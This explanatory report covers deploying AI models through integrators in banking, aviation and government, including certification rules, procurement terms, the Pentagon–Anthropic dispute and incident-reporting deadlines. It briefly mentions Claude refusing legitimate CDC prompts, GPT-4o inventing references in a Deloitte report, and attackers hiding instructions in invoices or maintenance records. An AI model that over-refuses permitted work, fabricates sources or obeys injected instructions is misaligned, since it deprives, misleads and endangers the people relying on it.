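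Replacing the model is faster if the integrator has prepared for it. Cognizant and DXC both say they can work with several developers, but the bank needs to know whether its own assistant has run on a second model and passed the same tests. In a report that Wraight describes, techUK argues that British finance doesn't need to own its technology as long as it has control and choice. TechUK represents technology companies, but its point is reasonable if the choice is available when the bank needs it. If Claude became unavailable and thousands of companies switched to OpenAI at the same time, OpenAI might not have enough computing power. A bank could also keep a smaller model with downloadable weights on its own computers, which would be less capable but might be good enough to read payslips.

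Manual work is the most dependable fallback, though a slow one. Suppose the bank receives 300 applications a day, and a loan officer needs 15 minutes for each with the assistant's draft or 45 minutes without it:

- With the assistant, the work takes 75 hours a day, or ten officers working seven and a half hours each.
- Without it, the same ten officers can process only 100 applications a day.
- The backlog grows by 200 a day and reaches 2,000 after ten working days.
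- To avoid a backlog, the bank would need 30 officers.

A bank that cut its staff from 30 to ten after installing the assistant has therefore made its exit plan much weaker, even if the written plan hasn't changed. It could keep some trained people in other departments, or decide in advance which applications to handle first.

None of these exits would help people the assistant has already refused. Switching models doesn't reveal which old decisions were wrong, so the plan should also preserve the records the bank needs to reassess them. The simplest test is to turn the assistant off for a day every few months and have the loan officers work without it. This would show how long the backlog takes to clear, and comparing the officers' estimates with the assistant's for the same applicants might also expose the error in the photographer's income.

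## Aviation: certified systems and ordinary airline IT

Aviation authorities must examine and approve flight software, such as an autopilot, before it is used on passenger flights, whereas a bank can usually start using a lending assistant without its supervisor's approval. Most of an airline's other software doesn't go through this kind of review, and the airline work that integrators have announced seems to be almost entirely on that other software.

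### Four groups of software

| Group | Examples | What an aviation authority checks | Place in the five integrator deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| On board aircraft | Autopilot, collision avoidance | The software itself, as part of the aircraft | None apparent |
| Air traffic control | Radar displays, flight-data processing | The organisation that runs the service and much of its equipment | None apparent |
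| Maintenance and flight operations | Defect records, fault prediction, flight planning | Mainly the organisation and its procedures | Possible, but no named system |
| Commercial and planning IT | Booking, check-in, crew planning | Rarely the software, though airlines must obey limits on crew hours | The most likely use |

DXC's June announcement named airlines among the clients whose systems it runs, but none of the alliance's four starting areas is specific to aviation. Two of them, rewriting old code and maintaining business software, could easily include an airline's booking system or maintenance records. TCS listed aviation among the sectors where it plans to use Claude, but didn't name an airline. Tredger (2026), in *TCS, Anthropic partner to boost Claude adoption in SA*, describes those sectors as ones where AI projects stall at the pilot stage. Across the five deals, the named client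 closest to aviation is Travelport, a travel technology company that is a client of Cognizant.

Airlines already use various kinds of AI. In her talk *AI Takes Flight*, Kim Macaulay of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, said 75 percent of airlines use it for customer service and 63 percent for core operations. She named old systems and the difficulty of combining data among the things holding airlines back. Integrators are hired to solve this kind of problem.

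PYMNTS's *AI Helped British Airways Reach Its Best On-Time Performance* (2026) reports that British Airways had an 86 percent on-time rate from Heathrow in early 2025, its best on record, and that its chief executive, Sean Doyle, credits AI tools. This is the airline's own explanation, and punctuality also depends on weather, staffing and how tightly an airline schedules its flights.

Other products are at an earlier stage. In October, *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the aviation software company's new agents "will initially handle" crew scheduling and disruption management. In August, *Agentic AI* (Falconer, 2026) covered efforts by Cognizant and several airports, including Munich, to use agents in passenger service and operations.

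### Why language models are hard to certify

Engineers who write flight software normally follow the DO-178C standard. It gives each piece of software a level based on the harm its failure could cause, from A for failures that could destroy the aircraft to E for failures that don't affect safety. At the higher levels, engineers must trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and to a test that confirms it.

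They need this paperwork because testing alone can't show that the most critical systems are safe enough. For large aircraft, authorities expect catastrophic failures to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To be 95 percent confident of that rate through testing, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years, so they must be able to explain why the design works.

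Nobody can explain a neural network in this way. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that its behaviour comes from training data instead of written requirements, and that people can't interpret its individual weights. Engineers also commonly check the quality of their tests by measuring how much of the code the tests have run. This doesn't work for a neural network because every input uses all of its neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100 percent while revealing almost nothing.

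Aviation specialists differ on how predictable AI systems are. EUROCAE, the European body that writes aviation equipment standards, says on its *WG-114* page that AI systems have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aerospace manufacturers, write that a trained model's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable". Their description fits a small network with fixed weights, which always gives the same answer to the same input. It fits a language model less well, because these models usually choose their words partly at random and can respond differently to two wordings of the same question.

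A model owned by another company is even harder to certify. In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls for records of how each version of a model was made, starting with the raw data, and for a new analysis if the computing platform changes. An integrator that builds on Claude doesn't have Anthropic's training data and doesn't control the host's computers. The developer may also retire the model within a few years, while an airliner can stay in service for 25 years.

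Some machine learning has reached the cockpit despite these obstacles. The latest collision-avoidance standards already use risk models developed through machine learning, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. But a narrow function like this is much easier to specify and test than a model that can answer questions about anything.

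### EASA's proposal and the FAA's case-by-case approach

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07. They would set general standards for trustworthy AI in aviation, including how to test a system, explain its output and keep people in control. EASA (2026) described its levels of AI in a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The examples in the table are illustrative.

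| EASA level | What the AI does | Example | In the 2025 proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no link to a decision | Sorting old safety reports by topic | No |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information or decide | Suggesting a cruising altitude to a pilot | Yes |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Changing a flight plan while a dispatcher supervises | Yes |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Flying a cargo drone unsupervised | No, only in draft guidance |

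The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning but leaves generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace, a drone news site. It therefore doesn't yet give an integrator a route to approval for a system built on Claude or GPT. EASA also plans to start with less critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will initially exclude AI components at the two highest assurance levels, A and B. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as ruling out, for now, systems that keep learning in operation.

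None of this is binding yet. Public comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. The industry had scheduled its own machine learning standard, ED-324, for mid-2026, but EUROCAE still lists it as a draft with a target date of December 31. The first edition will cover only levels C and D.

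The FAA has started with individual projects instead of general rules. It applies existing requirements where it can and otherwise agrees on special evidence with the manufacturer. Collins Aerospace, for example, proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins and the FAA chose it as a trial because a mistake would do little harm, which put it at level D. They then agreed on what Collins would have to show about the network's training data, operating conditions and test results.

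This gives other American manufacturers a precedent but not a set of rules. On September 28, 2026, the FAA had no draft aircraft certification policy open for comment. Its roadmap mainly distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, and doesn't rely on EASA's levels. The FAA intends to begin with learned AI in lower-risk roles.

The roadmap also makes the system designer and the AI developer responsible for showing that a system meets its requirements. This would be hard to reconcile with AI developers' standard terms of sale. Anthropic, for example, does not promise that Claude's answers are accurate. A manufacturer that wanted to use Claude in a cockpit would need a very different contract.

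### How uncertified software can affect safety

A language model used on the ground can contribute to an accident. Suppose an airline has 100 aircraft with an average of five open defects each, and a model summarises the defects every night for the people who plan repairs. If it leaves out one defect in 500, it will omit one a night on average. Most of these will be minor, such as a broken reading light, but eventually one could be a recurring hydraulic leak.

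A qualified engineer still has to sign before an aircraft returns to service after maintenance, but may never hear about a defect that the planners missed. Human review is also poor at catching omissions, because reviewers can find them only by reading the original records, which the summary was supposed to spare them. An ordinary program could do better by comparing the defect numbers in the summary with those in the database and rejecting any summary that leaves one out. This check wouldn't detect a serious leak that the model described as a small one.

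Crew planning has a similar weakness. EU rules limit a pilot to 100 hours of flying in any 28 consecutive days. Suppose a scheduling agent adds up hours by calendar month instead. A pilot who flies 60 hours in the last two weeks of March and 55 in the first two weeks of April would appear well within the limit in both months, but would have flown 115 hours in 28 days. Airlines already have conventional software that applies these limits, and the safest design would let the agent propose a roster but not bypass that software.

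Anthropic's usage policy has special rules for equipment that could hurt somebody. A roster or a defect summary isn't equipment, so both might count as ordinary office work under the policy.

### The attack on Collins Aerospace

A software failure can also stop flights without making them dangerous. Late on September 19, 2025, a cyberattack disabled MUSE, a Collins Aerospace system for check-in, boarding and baggage. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, confirmed that the cause was ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until someone pays. The attack shows how a failure at one supplier can disrupt many airlines, although it was not an AI failure.

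MUSE lets several airlines share check-in desks and boarding gates (Jackson, 2025, *Ransomware Attack Disrupted Airports Across Europe, Cyber Agency Confirms*). Sharing saves money and space, but an airline with excellent security can lose its check-in desks through an attack on another organisation. Computer Weekly listed Heathrow, Berlin, Brussels and Dublin among the airports affected by the ransomware attack.

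The disruption at each airport depended partly on how well staff could work by hand. RTX, which owns Collins, said that staff could get around the problem with manual check-in (quoted in BeyondMachines, 2025). At Heathrow, "the vast majority of flights" were still operating on Sunday, according to Bloomberg's *Europe Air Travel Snarls Continue After Cyberattack* (2025). Brussels, by contrast, cancelled 60 flights for Monday and asked for a 50 percent cut in capacity, Verdict reported.

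An integrator that runs AI agents for many airlines could create the same kind of dependence. DXC's OASIS already installs software updates for clients, so a bad update or a stolen login could in principle affect several clients at once. The agents might repair an outage faster than people could, unless the outage disabled them too. Airlines would still need staff who know how to check in passengers without the agents.

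### What Part-IS requires of airlines

The EU's security rules for aviation, known as Part-IS, cover airlines, maintenance companies, airports and air traffic control providers, among others. Each has to identify security risks that could affect aviation safety, reduce them, and put somebody in charge of the work. According to Mondaq, the rules apply from February 22, 2026, with a further 18 months to reach full compliance. In December 2026, an airline might therefore have written all the required policies without having shown that they work.

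An airline remains accountable for work it contracts out. For a supplier the rules don't cover, such as a typical integrator, EASA's *Supply chain* gives the airline two options. It can protect itself with its own controls, such as limiting what the integrator's login can reach, or require the integrator by contract to adopt controls.

Stricter requirements apply when a supplier manages an airline's information security, and the airline must make sure its aviation authority can oversee that supplier. If DXC used its planned cybersecurity agent to protect an airline's safety-related systems, the authority might want to examine how the agent works. An integrator that only maintains the booking system would probably never face that examination.

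*Back to Basics* (2025), by the training company Sassofia, explains that contractors that could expose an airline to safety-related security risks must also report security events to the airline. These reports help the airline meet its own reporting deadlines. Some suppliers are too large to report to each customer individually. For these, Sassofia's *Information Security Management System* (2026) suggests that the contract require an up-to-date list of weaknesses in the systems the airline uses. An airline might have to accept such a list instead of individual reports from a cloud host or an AI developer, and it would need somebody who can tell which weaknesses matter.

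Part-IS covers security risks that could affect safety, so a check-in failure that only strands passengers may fall outside it. It also doesn't cover accuracy. If a model omitted a defect because an attacker had hidden an instruction in a maintenance record, that would be a security event. The same omission made by mistake probably wouldn't be, although the aircraft would be just as unsafe.

### Are the existing aviation rules enough?

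American manufacturers mostly want to keep the current rules. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* argues that authorities should judge a whole system by its risk, whether or not it contains AI, and add rules only for "genuine gaps". The association thinks current certification largely suits AI that stays fixed after training. This position has considerable merit, because airlines and maintenance companies already have to manage safety risks whatever tools they use, and a rule that made AI harder to approve than equally risky software could keep a safer product off the market.

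The argument is less convincing for support tools. Authorities could leave most maintenance software uncertified partly because it did simple things. A database that fails to display open defects usually has a bug that somebody can reproduce and fix, whereas a language model may omit one defect in 500 with no obvious pattern. If an airline replaces the database with the model, the formal rules may stay the same while the risk changes. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI in maintenance to meet the same certification standards as any other aviation system (quoted by Halldale). But certifying every summary and search tool to those standards would be so expensive that airlines might keep using worse tools.

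EASA's September paper takes a more practical position between the two. A tool may not need its own approval if its output is fully and independently verified. If people rely on the output for safety without such a check, the tool should have to qualify, and the requirements should be stricter where the risk is greater. Under this test, a tool that produces rosters might need no approval if a conventional checker verifies them, while a tool that summarises defects would need approval if planners rely on its summaries without checking them.

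This seems the best of the three approaches, but how well it works depends on what counts as verification. Loan officers and doctors often fail to correct bad advice from AI, and a maintenance planner with 100 summaries to read is unlikely to do much better. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough. Its paper only states its approach, so the second proposal will have to turn the idea into rules that an airline's inspector can apply. Until then, an airline could test its planners by planting omissions in the summaries, as a bank can test its loan officers with planted errors.

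## Government: procurement, use limits and the loss of a supplier

Public bodies buy AI through many of the same companies that banks and airlines use, but they buy under procurement law, which changes some of the developer's terms. A government, unlike a bank, can also bar its contractors from using a particular developer's model. The Pentagon did this to Anthropic in 2026, and companies that had built Claude into their work had to find out where they used it and plan how to remove it.

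### Buying Claude through Carahsoft

American federal agencies buy much of their software through the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of pre-negotiated contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) manages. Carahsoft, a reseller, has offered Claude through the schedule. The agency orders from Carahsoft, which pays Anthropic. But the agency also agrees to terms with Anthropic itself, so unlike the fictional bank, it has a contract with the developer.

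In a version of these terms from mid-2025, Anthropic kept most of its commercial terms, including the usage policy, the refusal to promise accurate answers and the cap of 12 months' fees. The main changes concern matters on which federal law limits what an agency can sign:

| Subject | Position of a federal agency |
|---|---|
| Outsiders' claims against Anthropic | The agency doesn't have to cover them, because the Anti-Deficiency Act stops agencies from making open-ended promises to pay |
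| Disputes | Claims against the agency follow the Contract Disputes Act, and Anthropic keeps providing the service until they are resolved |
| Changes to the usage policy | They normally wait until the next order, unless the agency buys more in the meantime or the law requires the change |
| Quality | Anthropic promises that it developed Claude to work as its model card describes |

The last two give an agency a little more than a commercial customer gets. A bank's integrator has to follow a new usage policy when Anthropic introduces it, but an agency can often finish its current order under the old one. If the agency considers a change material, the two sides have to negotiate, although under another clause the agency agrees in advance that such updates aren't material.

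An agency that buys Claude through the reseller Carahsoft could lose access even if it has paid every bill. If Carahsoft doesn't pay Anthropic, Anthropic can suspend or end the agency's access, as far as federal contract law allows, and has no duty to supply the agency directly afterwards.

Agencies can also get a model through an integrator, which signs the main contract and either brings in the developer as a subcontractor or includes the model in a product. The Pentagon used Claude largely this way. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's platform partners accepted Anthropic's usage policy. The limits on what the military could do with Claude therefore came partly from contracts that other companies had signed.

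### What FedRAMP tests

Before an agency puts its data into a cloud service, the service normally needs authorisation under FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud security. An assessor checks the provider against a standard list of controls on matters such as who can log in, how the provider encrypts data and how quickly it repairs weaknesses. The list is longest at the "High" level, with about 400 controls. Claude received authorisation for High workloads in June 2025.

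An assessor could complete a FedRAMP security assessment without asking Claude any questions about an agency's work. The assessment doesn't measure how often a model is wrong, whether it treats similar people alike, or what it refuses to do. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this. An afternoon of testing Claude on the CDC's real questions would probably have revealed the problem beforehand.

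FedRAMP authorisation covers a particular cloud service, not everything an integrator builds on top of it, so the agency has to assess the added software and give its own permission to operate the whole system. The Pentagon and its cloud providers did more than this with Claude, testing each new version before use, partly by giving it prompts that resembled real tasks and comparing its answers with people's.

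### Who has to assess a high-impact use?

Suppose a federal benefits agency hires an integrator to build an assistant that recommends whether to approve disability claims. Two memoranda that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 set the main rules for this. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

M-25-21 treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on somebody's rights or safety. The disability assistant would qualify. The agency, not the integrator, must test the assistant before use and write an impact assessment, and somebody in the agency who didn't help develop the assistant must review that assessment. The agency must also monitor the assistant, train the staff who oversee it and give claimants a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to do this for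 the systems they already used, or stop using them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

The developer's secrecy about the model doesn't excuse the agency, because the agency can test the assistant on old claims, as the fictional bank can on old loan files. Formally, a disability claimant in the United States already has protections that the EU has postponed until December 2027 for loan applicants. But the memorandum instructs agencies, and a claimant generally can't sue to enforce it. It also exempts national security systems, so it doesn't cover most of what the Pentagon and Anthropic later argued about.

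M-25-22 tells agencies to avoid dependence on one supplier, to ask for notice before a supplier adds new AI features, and to forbid suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. It doesn't require every contractor to disclose its use of AI, but each agency has to consider whether to ask for disclosure when it wouldn't otherwise expect a contractor to use AI. If the agency doesn't ask, a consultant may be able to draft a report with a language model without telling the agency.

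Later changes have been more about political bias in the models and the government's freedom to use them. In December 2025, OMB told agencies to require language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and to obtain documents such as the model card and acceptable use policy from suppliers. In March 2026, GSA proposed a contract clause that would have gone further on disclosure by requiring contractors to identify the AI systems they used. It would also have let the government use those systems for any lawful purpose.

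The UK puts more weight on publication. Central government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts with people directly. The record explains what the tool does, who supplied it and how people oversee it. British procurement guidance also suggests questions that buyers can ask bidders about their use of AI, both in writing the bid and in delivering the service, but as in the United States, buyers decide whether to ask.

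### Deloitte Australia's refund

In Australia, a government department learned too late that a contractor had used AI. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it attributed a nonexistent book to one of his colleagues. He also found other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

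In October the department published a corrected version, in which Deloitte first disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o for part of the work. The model had run in the department's own Microsoft cloud account, yet an outside reader found the errors. Deloitte didn't publicly blame the model for them, and the department said the report's findings and recommendations still stood.

Deloitte gave up its final payment, reportedly about A$98,000, so taxpayers still paid more than three-quarters of the price. There is no sign that OpenAI or Microsoft paid anything, which is expected under developers' standard terms.

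The changes to procurement were modest. The government's AI plan for the public service, published that November, set out expectations for consultants who use AI and stated that they remain responsible for their work. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency already had model clauses requiring suppliers to get permission before using AI, but these applied only if a department put them in its contract.

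Disclosure alone wouldn't have removed the false references, though it might have led somebody to check them. These errors were unusually easy to prove, because anyone can look in a library catalogue to see whether a book exists. If an assistant wrongly advises someone against a disability claim, there is no similar clue that the advice is wrong.

### Telling an agency about Anthropic's support

A public body may also need to know who is helping to pay its contractor. Suppose an agency asks an integrator which of three models to use, and Anthropic has offered the integrator $200,000 towards a pilot with Claude. The integrator may believe Claude is best, but the agency can't treat the advice as independent. As with private clients, the subsidy will also make the pilot look cheaper than it is.

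Anthropic's partner agreement addresses this conflict of interest. A partner can't use programme benefits on a government project until it has told the public body in writing that Anthropic is providing them. The benefits shouldn't influence the partner's recommendations, and they mustn't create the appearance of a conflict. If Anthropic provides money, the public body has to benefit financially, for example through free or discounted services. Anthropic also recommends that partners check with the public body's contracting officer or ethics official first.

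This is stricter than anything the agreement requires for private clients, but the partner makes the promise to Anthropic, not to the agency. Anthropic takes no responsibility for checking that the disclosure is accurate. The written notice covers only benefits for the project in question, so an integrator that has received large sums for other clients' projects may not have to mention them unless the law or the agency requires it. An agency can close this gap by asking each bidder what it has received from any AI developer in the past few years.

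### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By mid-2025 the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov, and an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had relaxed its usage policy for this work, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

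In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but not those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, meaning a danger to national security, or perhaps treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

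Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". If Hegseth's ban had stood, an integrator with one small Pentagon contract couldn't have sold Claude to a bank. The government later conceded in court that Hegseth had no legal authority for the ban.

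The formal designations of March 3 were narrower. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the appeals court's account of one of them, and Hegseth made the other under a separate law. Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court, and the results conflict:

| Law | What the designation covers | Result in court |
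|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Pentagon purchases for national security systems | Blocked on March 26 and struck down on August 27, 2026 |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Work on Pentagon contracts | Upheld 2–1 on September 25, 2026; still in force |

The August ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide order. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the other case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic warned that American companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court hadn't decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably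 would.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how to use lawful weapons and tools, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. It also said it could no longer trust Anthropic, because the company might change a future version of Claude to reflect its own moral views. As evidence, it cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a related argument for a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks the court's August ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful uses.

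Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated when they wrote existing law. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also said the designation was punishment for its public statements on AI safety.

In August, Judge Rita Lin agreed with Anthropic about the punishment, finding that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The day after the designation, the official who had written the risk assessment emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The appeals court majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority was worried about "overly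 constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

Judge Lin had strong evidence against the fear that Anthropic would switch Claude off remotely. Anthropic can't reach, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and by the end of the case the Pentagon no longer relied on that risk. But a model can also fail an operation by refusing a request, and the CDC's experience shows that this happens. The CDC was using the commercial version, and the Pentagon could test Claude Gov for refusals beforehand, so the risk of refusals seems a good reason to test carefully or choose a different supplier, but it is a much weaker reason to label Anthropic a security threat.

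### Who could tell if the limits were broken?

On Claude Gov, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits at the centre of the dispute, and it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. The model's monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores, and the software couldn't block anything. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, only the Pentagon and perhaps its contractor would have known.

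This makes the limits weaker than either side's public statements might suggest, but they still have some value. A contractor that knowingly helped to break them would risk its contract with Anthropic, and an official who objected could point to a written rule. The customer also has to address the limits before the sale, when Anthropic could still refuse.

The incident with the executive shows how hard it is to check such a limit from outside. The executive raised the matter with a software vendor that supported the Pentagon's operations. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and its chief executive told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but the Pentagon still held the question against Anthropic. Other developers and integrators may conclude that it is safer not to ask about such uses.

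Since February, public bodies have also had reason to check a developer's limits on use before they build anything. OMB's requirement to obtain the acceptable use policy helps if someone compares the policy with what the agency plans to do. Integrators should make the same comparison, because a client may insist on a use that the developer forbids.

### What contractors had to do

On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to extend the ban to contractors. The ban applied to contractors' work for the Pentagon, and MeriTalk reported in April that they could still use Claude elsewhere. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) had pointed out in March that the contract clauses for national security systems didn't prohibit ordinary business with Anthropic.

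For a company that had built Claude into its products, the boundary was harder to find. The clauses under the surviving designation generally require a contractor to look for covered uses, report any within three business days, and plan how to reduce the risk. By July, agencies and large contractors were sending out their own forms, and Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) describes how much these differed. Some had a single box to tick, with wording so poor that a company could arguably tick either answer. Others asked about:

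- the company's own use of Claude
- products that contain or depend on it
- use by subcontractors and their suppliers
- plans to adopt it in future
- how long removal would take

A careless answer could be a crime, because many of the questionnaires cited the law against false statements to the government. Some requests went beyond what the contract required. A subcontractor that supplied several large companies could receive several different forms in the same week, and had to understand each one before signing it.

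It was especially unclear what to do about work Claude had already done. Trade associations told the court that members had no clear guidance for cases where "Anthropic-assisted work product is embedded" in what they sell. DXC, for example, could presumably put another model behind the agents in its OASIS platform, but the code Claude generated for the platform would still be there. Rewriting that code would be expensive and probably wouldn't improve security, since code doesn't stay connected to the model that wrote it.

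The contractor initially pays for the removal. Mayer Brown advises companies to record the extra labour and delays, because these may support a claim for more money from the government. A small subcontractor might wait a long time for that money, if the claim succeeds at all.

### Replacing a model at short notice

The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that GSA took Anthropic off the Multiple Award Schedule and its own AI site. Court orders later blocked the ban that prompted these steps, but an agency that wants to buy Claude through Carahsoft today should first check that it is back on the Schedule.

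This could happen quickly partly because a chatbot that employees open in a browser is easy to block. A model inside a larger system takes longer to replace. Suppose an integrator has 12 government systems built on Claude, and a team needs six weeks to move each one to another model and retest it. One team can finish four systems in 180 days, so the integrator would need three teams. With only one, it must miss the deadline for the other eight systems, turn them off or skip most of the testing.

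The Pentagon also had trouble giving up Claude. It wanted Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months while it barred other contractors from using it. Anthropic argued in court that this was an odd way to treat a dangerous supplier. It makes sense, though, for a customer that can't replace a model immediately.

Companies also reacted more strongly than the designations required. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which isn't part of the Pentagon, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Like a bank with a tested exit plan, an integrator that has tested a second model is better protected against this kind of shock.

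A rushed switch could also hurt claimants, who aren't party to the contract. If the agency replaced the model behind the disability assistant without repeating its tests, the new model might recommend refusing some claims that the old one would have recommended approving.

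## How an incident is detected, reported and corrected

A rushed model replacement is one way a system can go wrong after launch. Somebody can also break into it, or it can stop working, or it can run smoothly and make bad decisions. Most reporting rules suit break-ins and outages best. If a thief copies the fictional bank's customer records, several companies may have to report the theft within days, but quite possibly nobody has to report it when the lending assistant wrongly refuses the photographer.

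### Four kinds of incident

In a security breach, somebody enters a system or reads data without permission. The security team at the company that runs the system will probably notice first. Under a managed service, that company is often the integrator. But a breach can stay hidden for months because an intruder with a working login looks much like an employee.

An outage is much easier to spot. Loan officers see within minutes that drafts have stopped arriving, and the cloud host or developer may notice sooner because requests from many customers fail at once.

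When a system is working normally, its harmful decisions don't trigger an alert. A loan officer may realise that the assistant's figures are too low, or an auditor may find a pattern in the refusals, but otherwise the bank depends on complaints to discover the problem. The developer will probably be the last to hear about it, if it hears at all.

Misuse means using the model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud or a cyberattack. The developer's or host's classifiers often detect it first. In the lending example, the integrator receives the warning because it holds the account.

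One event can fit several of these descriptions. If an applicant hides an instruction in an invoice and the assistant recommends her loan because of it, the bank has suffered an attack, a misuse of the model and a wrong decision. The label determines which reporting deadline applies. Loan officers shouldn't have to choose the label, so the bank needs a way for them to report anything that looks odd and for specialists to classify it later.

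### Who has to report, and how fast

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines for reporting incidents under DORA, the EU's law on the resilience of financial companies' technology. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and two other federal bank regulators issued a joint rule on incident reporting for banks and their service providers.

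The EU AI Act sets separate incident-reporting duties for AI systems and models. *Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains the rules for high-risk systems. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the Act requires only that developers report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines, listed in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

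| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Bank or insurer, to its financial supervisor | First notice within 4 hours of classification and 24 hours of awareness; second report 72 hours after the first; final report a month after the second | Classifying the incident as major; becoming aware of it |
| US bank rule | Bank, to its main federal regulator | 36 hours | Determining that a serious enough incident has occurred |
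| US bank rule, service providers | Integrator or other service provider, to each affected bank | As soon as possible | Determining that an incident has disrupted service, or probably will, for four hours or more |
| Part-IS, the EU's aviation security rules | Airline or other aviation organisation, to its aviation authority | First notice at once; report within 72 hours | Learning of an incident or weakness that could seriously threaten flight safety |
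| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider, or where applicable the deployer, becoming aware |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it, to the AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Learning that the model was involved |
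| SB 53, California | Frontier developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | Discovering a critical safety incident |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Frontier developer, to the state's new AI office | 72 hours | Determining, or having good reason to believe, that a critical safety incident occurred |
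| Anthropic's partner agreement | Integrator, to Anthropic | 72 hours | Becoming aware of a confirmed security incident affecting Anthropic's confidential information |

Several of these deadlines are less strict than they look because they start only when a company reaches a conclusion about the incident. An American bank has 36 hours after it "determines" that an incident is serious, but the rule sets no fixed time for making that decision. DORA is stricter because it sets a limit of 24 hours from awareness. Even so, a bank that first treats an incident as minor and reclassifies it three weeks later has four hours from the reclassification. Banks get no extra time at weekends for the first two reports.

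The American rule for service providers is the only one in the table that already requires an integrator to warn its clients directly. OCC's *Bulletin 2021-55* (2021) explains that the provider must notify at least one contact the bank has chosen, or senior executives such as the chief executive and chief information officer if the bank hasn't chosen anyone. The rule covers only work that regulators can examine under the Bank Service Company Act.

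If an incident exposes personal data in the EU, data protection law usually gives the bank another 72-hour deadline, for notifying the data protection authority. An integrator that handles the data for the bank has to alert the bank without undue delay.

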